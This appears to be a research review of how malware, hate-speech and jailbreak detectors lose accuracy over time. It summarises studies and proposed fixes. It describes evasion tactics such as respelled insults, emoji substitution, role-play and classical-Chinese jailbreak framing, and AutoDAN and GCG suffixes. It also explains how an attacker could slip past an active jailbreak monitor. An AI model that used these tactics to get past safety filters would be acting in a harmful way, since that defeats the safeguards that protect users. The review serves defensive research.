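A detector can lose accuracy because new malware families appear or because existing families change. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) reviews attempts to separate these causes. In 2023 Chow and colleagues compared an old Android detector with ones trained on later data to find which families accounted for the losses, and found that changes in harmless apps mattered very little. In 2012 Singh and colleagues found no significant drift within the families they tracked, though these were few and the study used only static features.

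Kalný and colleagues found signs of change within malware families. They trained small decision trees on six Windows families in successive two-month windows and compared the rules the trees learned. With their best measure, larger changes in the rules were associated with larger losses of accuracy for every pair of families they tested. Six families are too few to show how much of the overall decline in detectors' accuracy comes from change within families.

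The TESSERACT results suggest that new malware families are an important reason detectors do worse on newer apps. DREBIN's F1 was 0.76 when the test included apps older than the training data, compared with 0.58 when all the test apps were newer. Training data contain relatives of older malware because old families persist, but they cannot contain families that appeared later.

The best recent data come from *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which collected 3.2 million files of six types, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The researchers trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12. It detected 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, so drift over three months had little effect on its performance.

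The 12 weeks did contain new families, but only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files came from the 75 families that had at least ten files in the test data and none in the training data. Missing all 2,709 files rather than catching them all would have lowered the overall detection rate by 0.9 percentage points.

Joyce and colleagues tested those 2,709 files separately and got an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.899, compared with 0.997 for the full test. They conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. They may well be right, but these two figures can't establish it, because malware was far rarer in the separate test, which lowers precision. At the threshold above, about 99% of alarms are correct in the full test. With the same detection and false positive rates, only 46% would be correct in the separate test.

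The evidence is much stronger for malware that evades detection. Joyce and colleagues assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files. None of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged these files at first, but at least five unrelated products flagged each one when VirusTotal scanned it again a month or more later. On this set, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.572, even though malware was more than twice as common as in the test of new families. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on the share of malware, also fell from 0.997 to 0.954.

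Many of these files date from the same year as the training data, so age does not explain the drop in detection. Whatever hid them from the antivirus products also made them harder to recognize for a detector trained on those products' verdicts.

### How much labelling slows the decay

Retraining requires labels, and manual analysis of malware is slow. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. They tested active learning, in which the detector selects the files for analysts to label. In the common version, called uncertainty sampling, it picks those closest to the boundary between malicious and harmless. The table shows the results for DREBIN with monthly retraining over two years, with working days calculated at 80 files a day.

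| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled | Working days | AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of labelling spread over two years brought more than half the improvement that labelling every app would have. But even with every app labelled, DREBIN stayed well below its cross-validated score of 0.91, presumably in part because some malware had appeared since the last monthly update.

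An alternative is to leave apps unclassified when the detector's confidence is low. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.72, about as much as labelling 1% of the apps did, but it quarantined 10,283 apps for someone to check. It slightly lowered MaMaDroid's AUT, from 0.32 to 0.28. The method only helps if the files with low-confidence predictions tend to be the ones the detector gets wrong.

Uncertainty sampling has the same limitation. If the detector confidently classifies a new malware family as harmless, the family's files lie far from the decision boundary and analysts never see them. Chen, Ding and Wagner tried to correct this with contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to place similar apps close together and dissimilar ones far apart, so malware from one family should form a tight group away from harmless apps. The system then selects new apps for labelling if they fit poorly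 with their nearest neighbours in the training data, even if the classifier is confident about them. With the same labelling budget, the method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method, and lowered the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%.

### Drift alarms and the wait for labels

Other researchers have tried to save effort by retraining only when the data change. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, group successive batches of malware into clusters and measure how well separated the clusters are. For each file they calculate the silhouette coefficient,

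S = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where *a* is its average distance to the other files in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the files in the nearest other cluster. If the average of *S* changes sharply from one pair of batches to the next, the system retrains the classifier. The resulting accuracy was generally within 1% of that from retraining at regular intervals and far above that of a classifier that was never updated. According to Kalný and colleagues, this took about 40% fewer retrained models.

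*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 400 experiments with four kinds of classifier and three kinds of drift alarm. The paper's new alarm learns a boundary around typical files and signals drift when the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside it changes. With each of the three alarms, classifiers were nearly as accurate as with regular retraining but needed far fewer updates, and the new alarm generally did best.

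These alarms work without labels, but the retraining that follows still needs them. The alarms also respond to changes in a whole batch, so they could easily miss a new family that makes up 1% of the files. Alharbi and Syed have designed a test that would help show how serious this is. It measures how many weeks after a significant drop in a detector's performance the alarm goes off, and compares that delay with the delay from simply monitoring performance.

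Antivirus verdicts are the easiest labels to obtain, but they take time to become reliable. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting the final verdict on each file, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts take about a year to stabilize. Antivirus products would have labeled all 6,315 malicious files in EMBER2024's challenge set "harmless" on the day the files first appeared. A detector retrained on those labels would have learned to classify the files as harmless, much as a jailbreak detector that trains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes.

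Human analysts can correct such labels sooner, but only for a small share of files. EMBER2024 contains 50,500 files for each week, which is only a sample of what VirusTotal receives. If analysts labeled 80 files a day, every day, they could label 560 of that week's files, or about 1%.

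## Hate speech and abuse classifiers, 2017 to the present

Social media companies and news sites use classifiers to find abuse in posts. Users evade these classifiers much as spammers evade filters, but here people also disagree about which posts are abusive. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) notes that Britain, Canada and France have laws against hate speech, which the First Amendment protects in the US, and that many studies had conflated hate speech with merely offensive language.

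The correct label for a text can also change. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. When a word becomes an insult, or a group reclaims a slur, some old training labels become wrong. This does not happen in the kind of drift that Piet and colleagues describe.

### Respelled insults and harmless negations

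Perspective, a classifier from Google and Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. It learned from millions of comments rated by panels of ten people. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, February 2017) tested nine abusive phrases from Perspective's website, respelling the insults by adding dots or spaces, or by doubling or swapping letters. The scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. Writing "stupid" as "st.upid" took one phrase from 86% to 2%. A respelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of respellings.

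Adding "not" to the original phrases made them harmless, but Perspective still scored them 65% to 84%. Its scores apparently depended far more on the insulting words than on the rest of the sentence. Nine hand-picked phrases can't establish a detection rate, but they show that evasion took little effort.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested this more systematically in *HateCheck*, with 3,728 short sentences covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless language. They chose the kinds partly by interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. In December 2020 Perspective caught between 68% and 89% of hateful sentences with respellings, depending on the type of respelling. It had probably improved since 2017, although this test used different sentences and Perspective's identity attack score instead of its toxicity score.

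Negation remained a serious weakness. Perspective correctly passed only 3.8% of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die", and fewer than a fifth of those that quoted or criticized hate to oppose it. Overall, it caught 89.5% of the hateful sentences but wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless ones, which Röttger and colleagues had written to resemble hate. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful, so the results cover only cases with a clear answer.

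### Later posts and other datasets

*HALTT* (2026), which presents a method for tracing hateful terms over more than a century, states that hate speech classifiers lose accuracy sharply on text from distant periods. It cites, among others, Florio and colleagues (2020), who trained classifiers on 11,009 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, mostly about immigration. They tested the classifiers on monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. The F1 score of their better classifier, based on the Italian language model AlBERTo, fell from 0.56 to 0.33 over those six months.

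However, the share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, which lowers F1 by itself, as in the malware tests. The classifier's detection rate rose from 54% to 71%, while the published figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 17% to 24%. If both rates had stayed at their September values, the lower share of hateful tweets would have cut F1 to 0.32. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the classifier decayed.

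A comparison on the same test sample gives better evidence that recent training data help. On tweets from February 2019, AlBERTo had an F1 of 0.43 after training on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months, compared with 0.33 after training on the older tweets. Training on both sets gave 0.41. Some of the gain may have come from learning that hate had become rarer, since the updated classifier flagged far fewer harmless tweets but also caught less of the hate.

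The same problem affects a newer result from Di Bonaventura and colleagues, who tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 of OpenAI's GPT-4o on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and they suggest that models rely on older meanings of words. But one small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. If so, GPT-4o's detection rate stayed at about 81%, and only its false positive rate got worse, from about 31% to 36%. GPT-4o's training data also extended to 2023, so the test included no posts from after that data ends.

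Their test of new vocabulary avoids the problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained a recently coined word and the other an older equivalent. GPT-4o labeled the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Perspective did so in only 2.9%.

Classifiers usually lose much more performance when they are moved to another dataset. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, most commonly drops by 20 to 40 points. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) cites a comparison of four datasets in which the loss ranged from 2 to 30 points. The amount of training data matters less than whether the datasets share topics and definitions, so part of the loss comes from people labelling similar posts differently. Topics probably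 also explain some of the loss over time. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found larger effects in datasets collected with keywords, especially keywords about particular events.

### Anti-Asian abuse during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic brought new accusations and insults against Asian people, who were already targets of hate. Nghiem and Morstatter (2021) found in *Stop Asian Hate!* that established detectors often missed this abuse. The model they built to detect it improved macro F1 by up to 8.8% over a strong baseline.

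A few thousand labels were enough for a usable classifier. *How Much Hate with #china?* (2022) describes one built from a dataset of 3,355 labelled tweets, which had an F1 of 0.76 on hate speech in test data from the same collection. Subtler abuse was harder to detect. *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech* (2024) reports an F1 of 0.89 for anti-Asian hate but only 0.69 for speech that explicitly or implicitly promotes violence against Asian people.

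### Four rounds of trying to fool the classifier

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) paid people to invent new abuse because waiting for it to appear is slow. They first trained a model on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Trained annotators then wrote hateful and harmless sentences that they hoped the model would misclassify, and saw its classification immediately. Other annotators checked the labels, and the researchers retrained the model on the accumulated data before the next round. Each of the four rounds produced about 10,000 entries.

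In round 1, annotators wrote sentences from their own ideas. In round 2, they received a list of known weaknesses, and half of that round's entries were minimal edits of other entries that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target from an ethnic group to "the local council". Rounds 3 and 4 kept these paired edits, and annotators based their sentences on real hateful posts.

The table shows how often each model misclassified the new entries in its round, followed by its macro F1 on test entries from all four rounds.

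| Training data | Error rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 54.7% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Plus round 1 | 34.3% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Plus round 2 | 27.8% | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Plus round 3 | 27.7% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The error rate halved even though the annotators were getting better at fooling the model. Nearly all the improvement came from the first two retrainings. Some of the remaining errors may reflect disputed labels, because agreement among annotators fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4 (1 is perfect agreement).

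The examples clearly helped in a way that sheer quantity had not. A model trained only on round 2, about 8,000 entries, scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on the four test sets, while the original model, trained on nearly 60 times as much data, scored between 0.45 and 0.66. Annotators had also written the round 1 examples to fool a classifier, but a model trained only on those scored just 0.48 on round 3 and 0.52 on round 4. The list of weaknesses and the paired edits probably explain much of round 2's advantage, though they also made round 2 resemble the later test sets. Vidgen and colleagues had no control group in which the same annotators wrote equally many ordinary examples, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of fooling the model from that of careful labels and varied text.

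Results on outside tests conflict. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last, but the list of weaknesses in round 2 covered many of the things HateCheck tests. On the Reddit posts that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used, the later models did no better than the first. The four models' average F1 scores, in order of round, were 0.60, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59.

### Hate written with emoji

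In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment to abuse containing emoji. Annotators tried to fool a model trained on the public datasets and all four rounds of adversarial text, using sentences with at least one emoji. The model's error rate rose by 35 percentage points, to over 60%. The four text rounds had included little abuse of this kind, and training on them gave the model little protection against it.

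The model recovered quickly with retraining. Annotators wrote new examples for a week, and retraining on about 2,000 of them cut the error rate by 24 points. A second week of writing and retraining cut it by only one more point. After the first retraining, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on the emoji test data and slipped only from 0.85 to 0.84 on the older text. New labels were enough because the model could already process emoji as part of the text, whereas image spam had required new features.

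Perspective's detection rate depended heavily on how the emoji was used. When an emoji replaced the name of the targeted group, Perspective caught 14% of hateful sentences, compared with 98% when words named the group. When a second emoji replaced the threat or insult as well, it caught none. But it caught 93% of plainly hateful sentences with a cheerful emoji added at the end, because the words alone were enough to classify them correctly.

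### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Developers of a deployed classifier have real traffic to learn from, but very little of it is harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, a forerunner of the guard models that now screen chatbots. Only 0.017% of the sampled user prompts contained hateful threats.

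They used active learning to choose what to label, combining uncertainty sampling with random items and items that scored above a threshold. About 40% of the selected items contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For hateful threats, the share rose 22-fold, from 0.03% to 0.67%. As with malware, uncertainty sampling would miss a new kind of abuse that the classifier confidently labels as harmless. The random items could reveal it, but if it were as rare as hateful threats, 2,000 of them would contain fewer than one example on average.

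Markov and colleagues also generated examples of rare harms with GPT-3 and wrote templates to correct specific mistakes. An early version of their classifier had labelled the phrase "black women" hateful, so they paired insults about groups with the same insults about objects, such as a black blanket. To label these pairs correctly, the classifier had to use both the insult and its target.

Public datasets posed another difficulty because they consisted largely of short posts, unlike the long prompts in OpenAI's traffic. The team tried domain adversarial training, in which the adversary is a component of the network instead of a person writing attacks. The training objective is

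min { L_c + λ max L_d },

where *L_c* is the ordinary classification error and *L_d* measures how well the adversarial component, called a critic, can separate public text from real traffic. The critic maximizes *L_d*, while the rest of the network learns features that make the two sources look alike. This needs samples of real traffic but no labels for them.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's traffic, without and with this method.

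| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.06 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.45 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.09 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.51 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples from traffic | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.44 / 0.53 |

Domain adversarial training was valuable when labels were scarce, and synthetic data helped with detecting hate, but for hate and self-harm neither helped nearly as much as labelled examples from the traffic itself. These figures reflect ordinary users more than people determined to evade the classifier. OpenAI's internal testers looked for further weaknesses before each release, and the team acknowledged that the classifier still handled typos and adversarial spellings poorly.

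### Coded language and language models as moderators

Users also invent code words to avoid moderation, a practice known as algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off, since a code that hides its meaning from a classifier may also hide it from readers. Jailbreakers can use more obscure codes because only the target model has to understand them.

A language model can moderate from written instructions, so a defender can explain an evasion tactic to it without collecting thousands of examples. *IYKYK* (2025) cites an experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues on dogwhistles, phrases whose hateful meaning only insiders are supposed to recognize. A language model identified the hidden meanings better when the prompt explained what a dogwhistle is. *Cracking the Code* (2025) found that telling models about common types of coded expression consistently improved their detection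 of implicit hate in Chinese and English. Defenders can add such hints quickly, but someone has to notice the type of code first.

Models still make different kinds of errors. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) gave several models from 2024 and 2025 a definition and examples of coded language, then tested them on Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites evidence that moderation systems based on language models make substantially inconsistent decisions. It also cites evidence that smaller fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on most of 16 text classification datasets.

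A classifier can combine fine-tuning with broad knowledge. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a language model on many hate speech datasets, leaving out each test dataset in turn. The model generally did better on the omitted dataset than it did with the same prompt but without this training. Size also appears to help, since larger models transferred better to unfamiliar datasets in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025).

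Developers still have to notice when a classifier needs updating. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that monitoring all text together can miss changes in the harmful portion, and that retraining on a mix that includes difficult examples catches more toxic posts than retraining on a random balanced sample. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) warns that moderation models may forget older material as they adapt to new threats. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided this by keeping all the earlier text in the training data when they added examples with emoji.

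## How a detector trained in early 2023 fared against that year's later jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime*, by Julien Piet and colleagues, tested a jailbreak detector on prompts newer than those it was trained on, as malware researchers do with their detectors. AI companies keep their users' prompts private, so the researchers pieced together a record of 2023 from public sources, and how they did this affects what the results mean.

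### Reconstructing ten months of jailbreaks

The dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on how well they worked. Each exploit had a placeholder where users could insert any harmful request. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 exploits.

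Votes don't measure how often people used each exploit, so the researchers modelled usage. They assumed that novices choose an exploit with a probability proportional to its net votes *v* (upvotes minus downvotes), while experienced users choose in proportion to *dv/dt*, the rate at which its votes are rising. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, about 3,000 in all, and each draw was equally likely to use either rule. Suppose the site lists an old exploit with 900 votes that gains 2 a day, and a new one with 100 votes that gains 18 a day. A novice picks the new one 10% of the time and an experienced user 90% of the time, so it makes up about half of that day's sample. An exploit entered the sample only once it had gone viral, so the sample excludes the period when few people knew about it.

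The other 900 or so jailbreaks came mainly from JailbreakHub, an existing collection of prompts from Discord, Reddit and similar sites. Only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts it listed as jailbreaks were universal. Many of the rest were long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. The researchers removed these stories because they could not be reused for other requests.

The researchers then gave almost every jailbreak its own harmful request, drawn at random from published collections, which kept the detector from memorizing a few common requests. Because the mix of requests did not change over the year, the dataset can only show drift in the jailbreaks.

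The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. Piet and colleagues ran these prompts through Mistral, a small language model, and checked by hand the 1,200 that got a toxic response. They found 54 jailbreaks among them. Nearly all the jailbreaks in the dataset therefore come from different sources than the harmless prompts, which may somewhat inflate the detection rates below. A harmful request without an exploit counts as harmless in this dataset, because the detector is meant to find jailbreaks.

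### Nine months without retraining

The detector was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks after training on the first month of data and 5.5% nine months later. Its performance fell much less than that of the Android malware detectors, although the share of jailbreaks it missed rose more than twentyfold.

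The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers averaged their results over 28-day windows, each containing 280 jailbreaks sampled from the website and a smaller number from the forums. A miss rate of 5.5% is therefore only about 20 missed prompts, which might all use the same one or two exploits.

Piet and colleagues compared this fixed detector with two that they retrained every week on all the data collected so far. They gave one the correct label for every new prompt, which would take far more human labelling than is practical for a real service. The other used human labels for the first month and its own labels after that.

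| Detector | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Across ten runs with different random seeds, the margin of error was 2 percentage points for the fixed detector but less than 0.1 points for the retrained ones. When the researchers retrained the self-labelling detector monthly instead of weekly, it still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month.

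Self-labelling worked because the exploits changed slowly. The detector's confidence on the hardest jailbreaks declined only gradually, so it still labelled most new variants correctly, and training on those prepared it for the next ones. Repetition in the dataset probably helped too. The 3,000 jailbreaks from the website use only 74 of the 76 exploits, so each appears about 40 times on average, with different payloads. Once the detector had labelled a few copies of an exploit correctly, its next version could train on them before classifying dozens more.

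### When self-labelling failed

Self-labelling depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of this data instead of a month, the self-labelling detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the table shows its detection rate at 0.3%. At that same false positive rate, a fixed detector trained on the same week caught 95.5% of jailbreaks.

| Retraining interval | Human labels | Own labels |
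|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

With less frequent retraining, the benefit disappeared. At a false positive rate of 1%, retraining the detector on its own labels appeared to make it worse. The retrained detector caught between 96.3% and 97.5% of jailbreaks, depending on the retraining interval, while the fixed detector caught 98.0%.

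The researchers also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about. Even with a full month of initial data, retraining on the half it was least sure about cut the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, and retraining on the tenth it was least sure about cut it to 96.8%. Choosing uncertain files worked well in the malware studies because analysts then supplied the correct labels, but here the detector had to label the prompts itself, and these were the ones it was most likely to get wrong.

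The choice of model also mattered. The detection rate of TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, rose only from 93.5% to 94.6% when it was trained on its own labels, but reached 99.7% with human ones. With the larger model frozen and only a final classification layer trained, self-labelling lowered the detection rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. Both detectors could therefore learn the new jailbreaks, but their own labels weren't accurate enough to train them well.

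Piet and colleagues ran each of these further experiments only once, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance. But the gap between human labels and the detector's own labels appears in all of them. Self-labelling matched human labelling only when the researchers fine-tuned all of the larger model, started with a month of labelled data and retrained on every prompt.

### Two families absent from the data

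The dataset contains only jailbreaks written by people. To test a completely different kind of attack, the researchers used AutoDAN and GCG, two methods in which a computer searches for text that makes a model comply. They generated 32 AutoDAN suffixes and 24 GCG suffixes and combined each with 50 harmful requests, which gave 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 1,200 GCG prompts. About three-quarters of these prompts got a harmful response.

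| Share detected | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector, all prompts | 9% | 12% |
| Active monitoring, all prompts | 40% | 59% |
| Retrained detector, successful prompts only | 10% | 14% |
| Active monitoring, successful prompts only | 51% | 79% |

The continuously retrained detector missed about nine in ten of these attacks, though it had caught 99.7% of the year's ordinary jailbreaks. Retraining it on its own labels would have done little to correct the misses.

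The suffixes were unfamiliar, but the harmful requests beside them were undisguised. The detector still missed many of them, which suggests it had mostly learned to recognize the style of 2023's exploits. Its training encouraged this, since nearly every jailbreak carried a different payload and harmful requests without an exploit counted as harmless.

### Testing what a suspected exploit unlocks

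Active monitoring, the second method in the table, looks for jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. A universal jailbreak should work with many harmful requests, so the monitor separates the exploit from the rest of a suspicious prompt and tries it with other requests. This method needs no training examples of jailbreaks.

First, OpenAI's moderation classifier checks the model's response. If the response is harmless, the process stops there. This keeps the cost down, because most prompts never reach the later steps, but the monitor will usually miss jailbreaks that fail.

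A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then separates the exploit *e* from its payload and replaces the payload with a placeholder. It did this correctly for 95% of the jailbreaks in a separate test.

Finally, the monitor inserts ten other harmful requests, *q₁* to *q₁₀*, into the placeholder and sends each combination to Mistral. The researchers chose requests from ten different categories of harm, all of which the model normally refuses. The moderation classifier checks the ten responses, and the monitor calculates

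score(*e*) = number of different harm categories found in the responses to *e* ‖ *q₁*, …, *e* ‖ *q₁₀*.

If the score is at least 5, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Suppose a user asks for instructions for stealing a motorcycle, wrapped in a story about a character without rules, and the model answers. If the story is a universal jailbreak, Mistral will also answer requests about weapons, self-harm and other topics, and the score will be high. If the story has no real effect, Mistral will refuse and the score will be near zero. Mistral might also ignore the inserted requests and keep writing about motorcycles, as it often did with long prompts or ones written for a single purpose. The monitor counts categories instead of harmful responses so that this case, where all ten responses are harmful in the same way, scores 1.

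On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that got a harmful response and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, at a false positive rate of 1%. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the detection rate, but its tables show that this is the miss rate.) The monitor did worse than the retrained detector, but its performance stayed constant over the ten months. It missed many AutoDAN and GCG prompts because the language model had trouble separating the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

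Some of its false alarms came from harmful requests that Mistral would answer even without a jailbreak. Others came from innocent prompts with sensitive words, such as a request to summarize a study of parents' awareness of child abuse. At a rate of 1%, a busy service would get far too many false alarms to block users automatically or to retrain on the monitor's labels. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

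The monitor also depends on a second model, Mistral. If an exploit works on the chatbot but not on Mistral, the score will be low and the monitor will miss it. An attacker who writes a new exploit for each request could avoid the monitor altogether.

### What the 2023 data leave out

Piet and colleagues tested only single-message attacks that work for many different requests. They acknowledge that attacks spread over several messages, or written for a single purpose, may drift differently. The experiment also does not include attackers who adapt to the detector. The people who posted on JailbreakChat wanted to get past the safety training of ChatGPT and similar models, so their exploits changed in response to those models and not to the detector.

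The voting model is another source of uncertainty. It determined how often each exploit appeared in about three-quarters of the jailbreaks, and new exploits could have spread faster or slower under different assumptions about users. The researchers argue for active monitoring because they think new techniques will probably emerge over periods longer than the ten months they studied.

### Later records of real use

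Longer records of real conversations give some support to the finding of slow drift. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) collected 2.2 million conversations and measured features such as vocabulary, predictability and length in a sample of about 104,000. They used WildChat to study changes over time because it was the only large collection with dates covering a long enough period. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages hardly changed.

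However, this is weak evidence about attack families. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's messages and the model's responses were toxic, regardless of the user's method. A new family of attacks could replace an old one without changing the average complexity, and a politely worded jailbreak with a harmful payload might not count.

A company's records from 2026 show much larger gaps appearing within weeks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. From April to June, the company found 15 kinds of threat that required retraining. The researchers tested the March version on six of them, mostly with prompts from customers' traffic. The last column gives the F1 of the first version trained on each threat.

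| New threat | What was new | F1, March version | F1, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play framing | Attack method | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | Attack method | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Mathematical symbols | Attack method | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Dangerous safety advice | Kind of harm | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | Kind of harm | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| False territorial claims | Kind of harm | 0.22 | 0.99 |

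The March version scored lowest on mathematical symbols, gambling and territorial claims. The last two are kinds of harm, which the 2023 experiment held constant. These scores show that a guard trained on about 200,000 examples can have serious gaps that users find almost immediately. They don't measure this guard's average decline, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past it. The data also come from the company that sells the product.

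A low F1 sometimes reflected false alarms rather than missed attacks. The March version caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful prompts and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. Role-play was not a new method in 2026, but this guard had not learned to distinguish its harmful uses from its harmless ones.

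To teach the guard about new threats, Sangfor's staff confirm each threat and collect at least 30 examples, rather than relying on the guard's own labels. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples based on them. Retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Ming and colleagues say the company keeps the human check partly because it makes the system harder for attackers to poison.

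### Noticing that an attack is new

If defenders could automatically detect prompts unlike the training data, they would know when to ask for human labels. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a guard measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of familiar prompts and updates itself only if the distance is large.

Ming and colleagues tested this guard on their six threats. For four of them, it flagged 20% to 60% of the prompts as unfamiliar, but it flagged none of the false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, which read like ordinary text. Without an update, its F1 stayed at 0.19 on the territorial claims and 0.70 on the safety advice.

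A group of prompts may reveal more than any one of them. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each incoming attack with attacks from every known source, where a source is one attack method used on one language model. For source *k* they calculate

*p_k* = (1 + number of stored attacks at least as unusual for source *k* as the new one) / (*n_k* + 1),

where *n_k* is the number of stored attacks. If none of 99 stored attacks is as unusual, *p_k* is 0.01.

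For each source *k*, the method averages −log *p_k* over the latest ten attacks. This average should be around 1 if the attacks come from that source, and higher values are evidence against it. The alarm goes off only if the lowest of these averages is above a threshold three times in a row, so a switch from one familiar attack method to another should rarely set it off.

This version detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and another that accumulated evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing defence and sent every prompt after an alarm for stricter review, the share of originally successful jailbreaks they stopped rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. But both versions assume a stream containing only attacks. A real service would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, which is hardest when its classifier labels a new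 family of attacks harmless.

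## Guard models tested on unfamiliar attacks, 2023 to 2026

Piet and colleagues trained their own detector, so they knew which jailbreaks it was trained on. Most companies that run a chatbot instead use a ready-made guard model, often knowing little about what it was trained on. Since 2025 several groups have tested these models on attacks meant to be unfamiliar, and compared specialized detectors with general language models asked whether a prompt is harmful.

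### How developers build a guard model

Meta built the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on examples labelled according to a written harm policy. Llama Guard takes the policy and a conversation as input and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", it also includes the category of harm.

What a policy counts as harmful can affect a guard model's results as much as the choice of model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial". Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests if "controversial" counted as harmful, but 82.3% if it did not.

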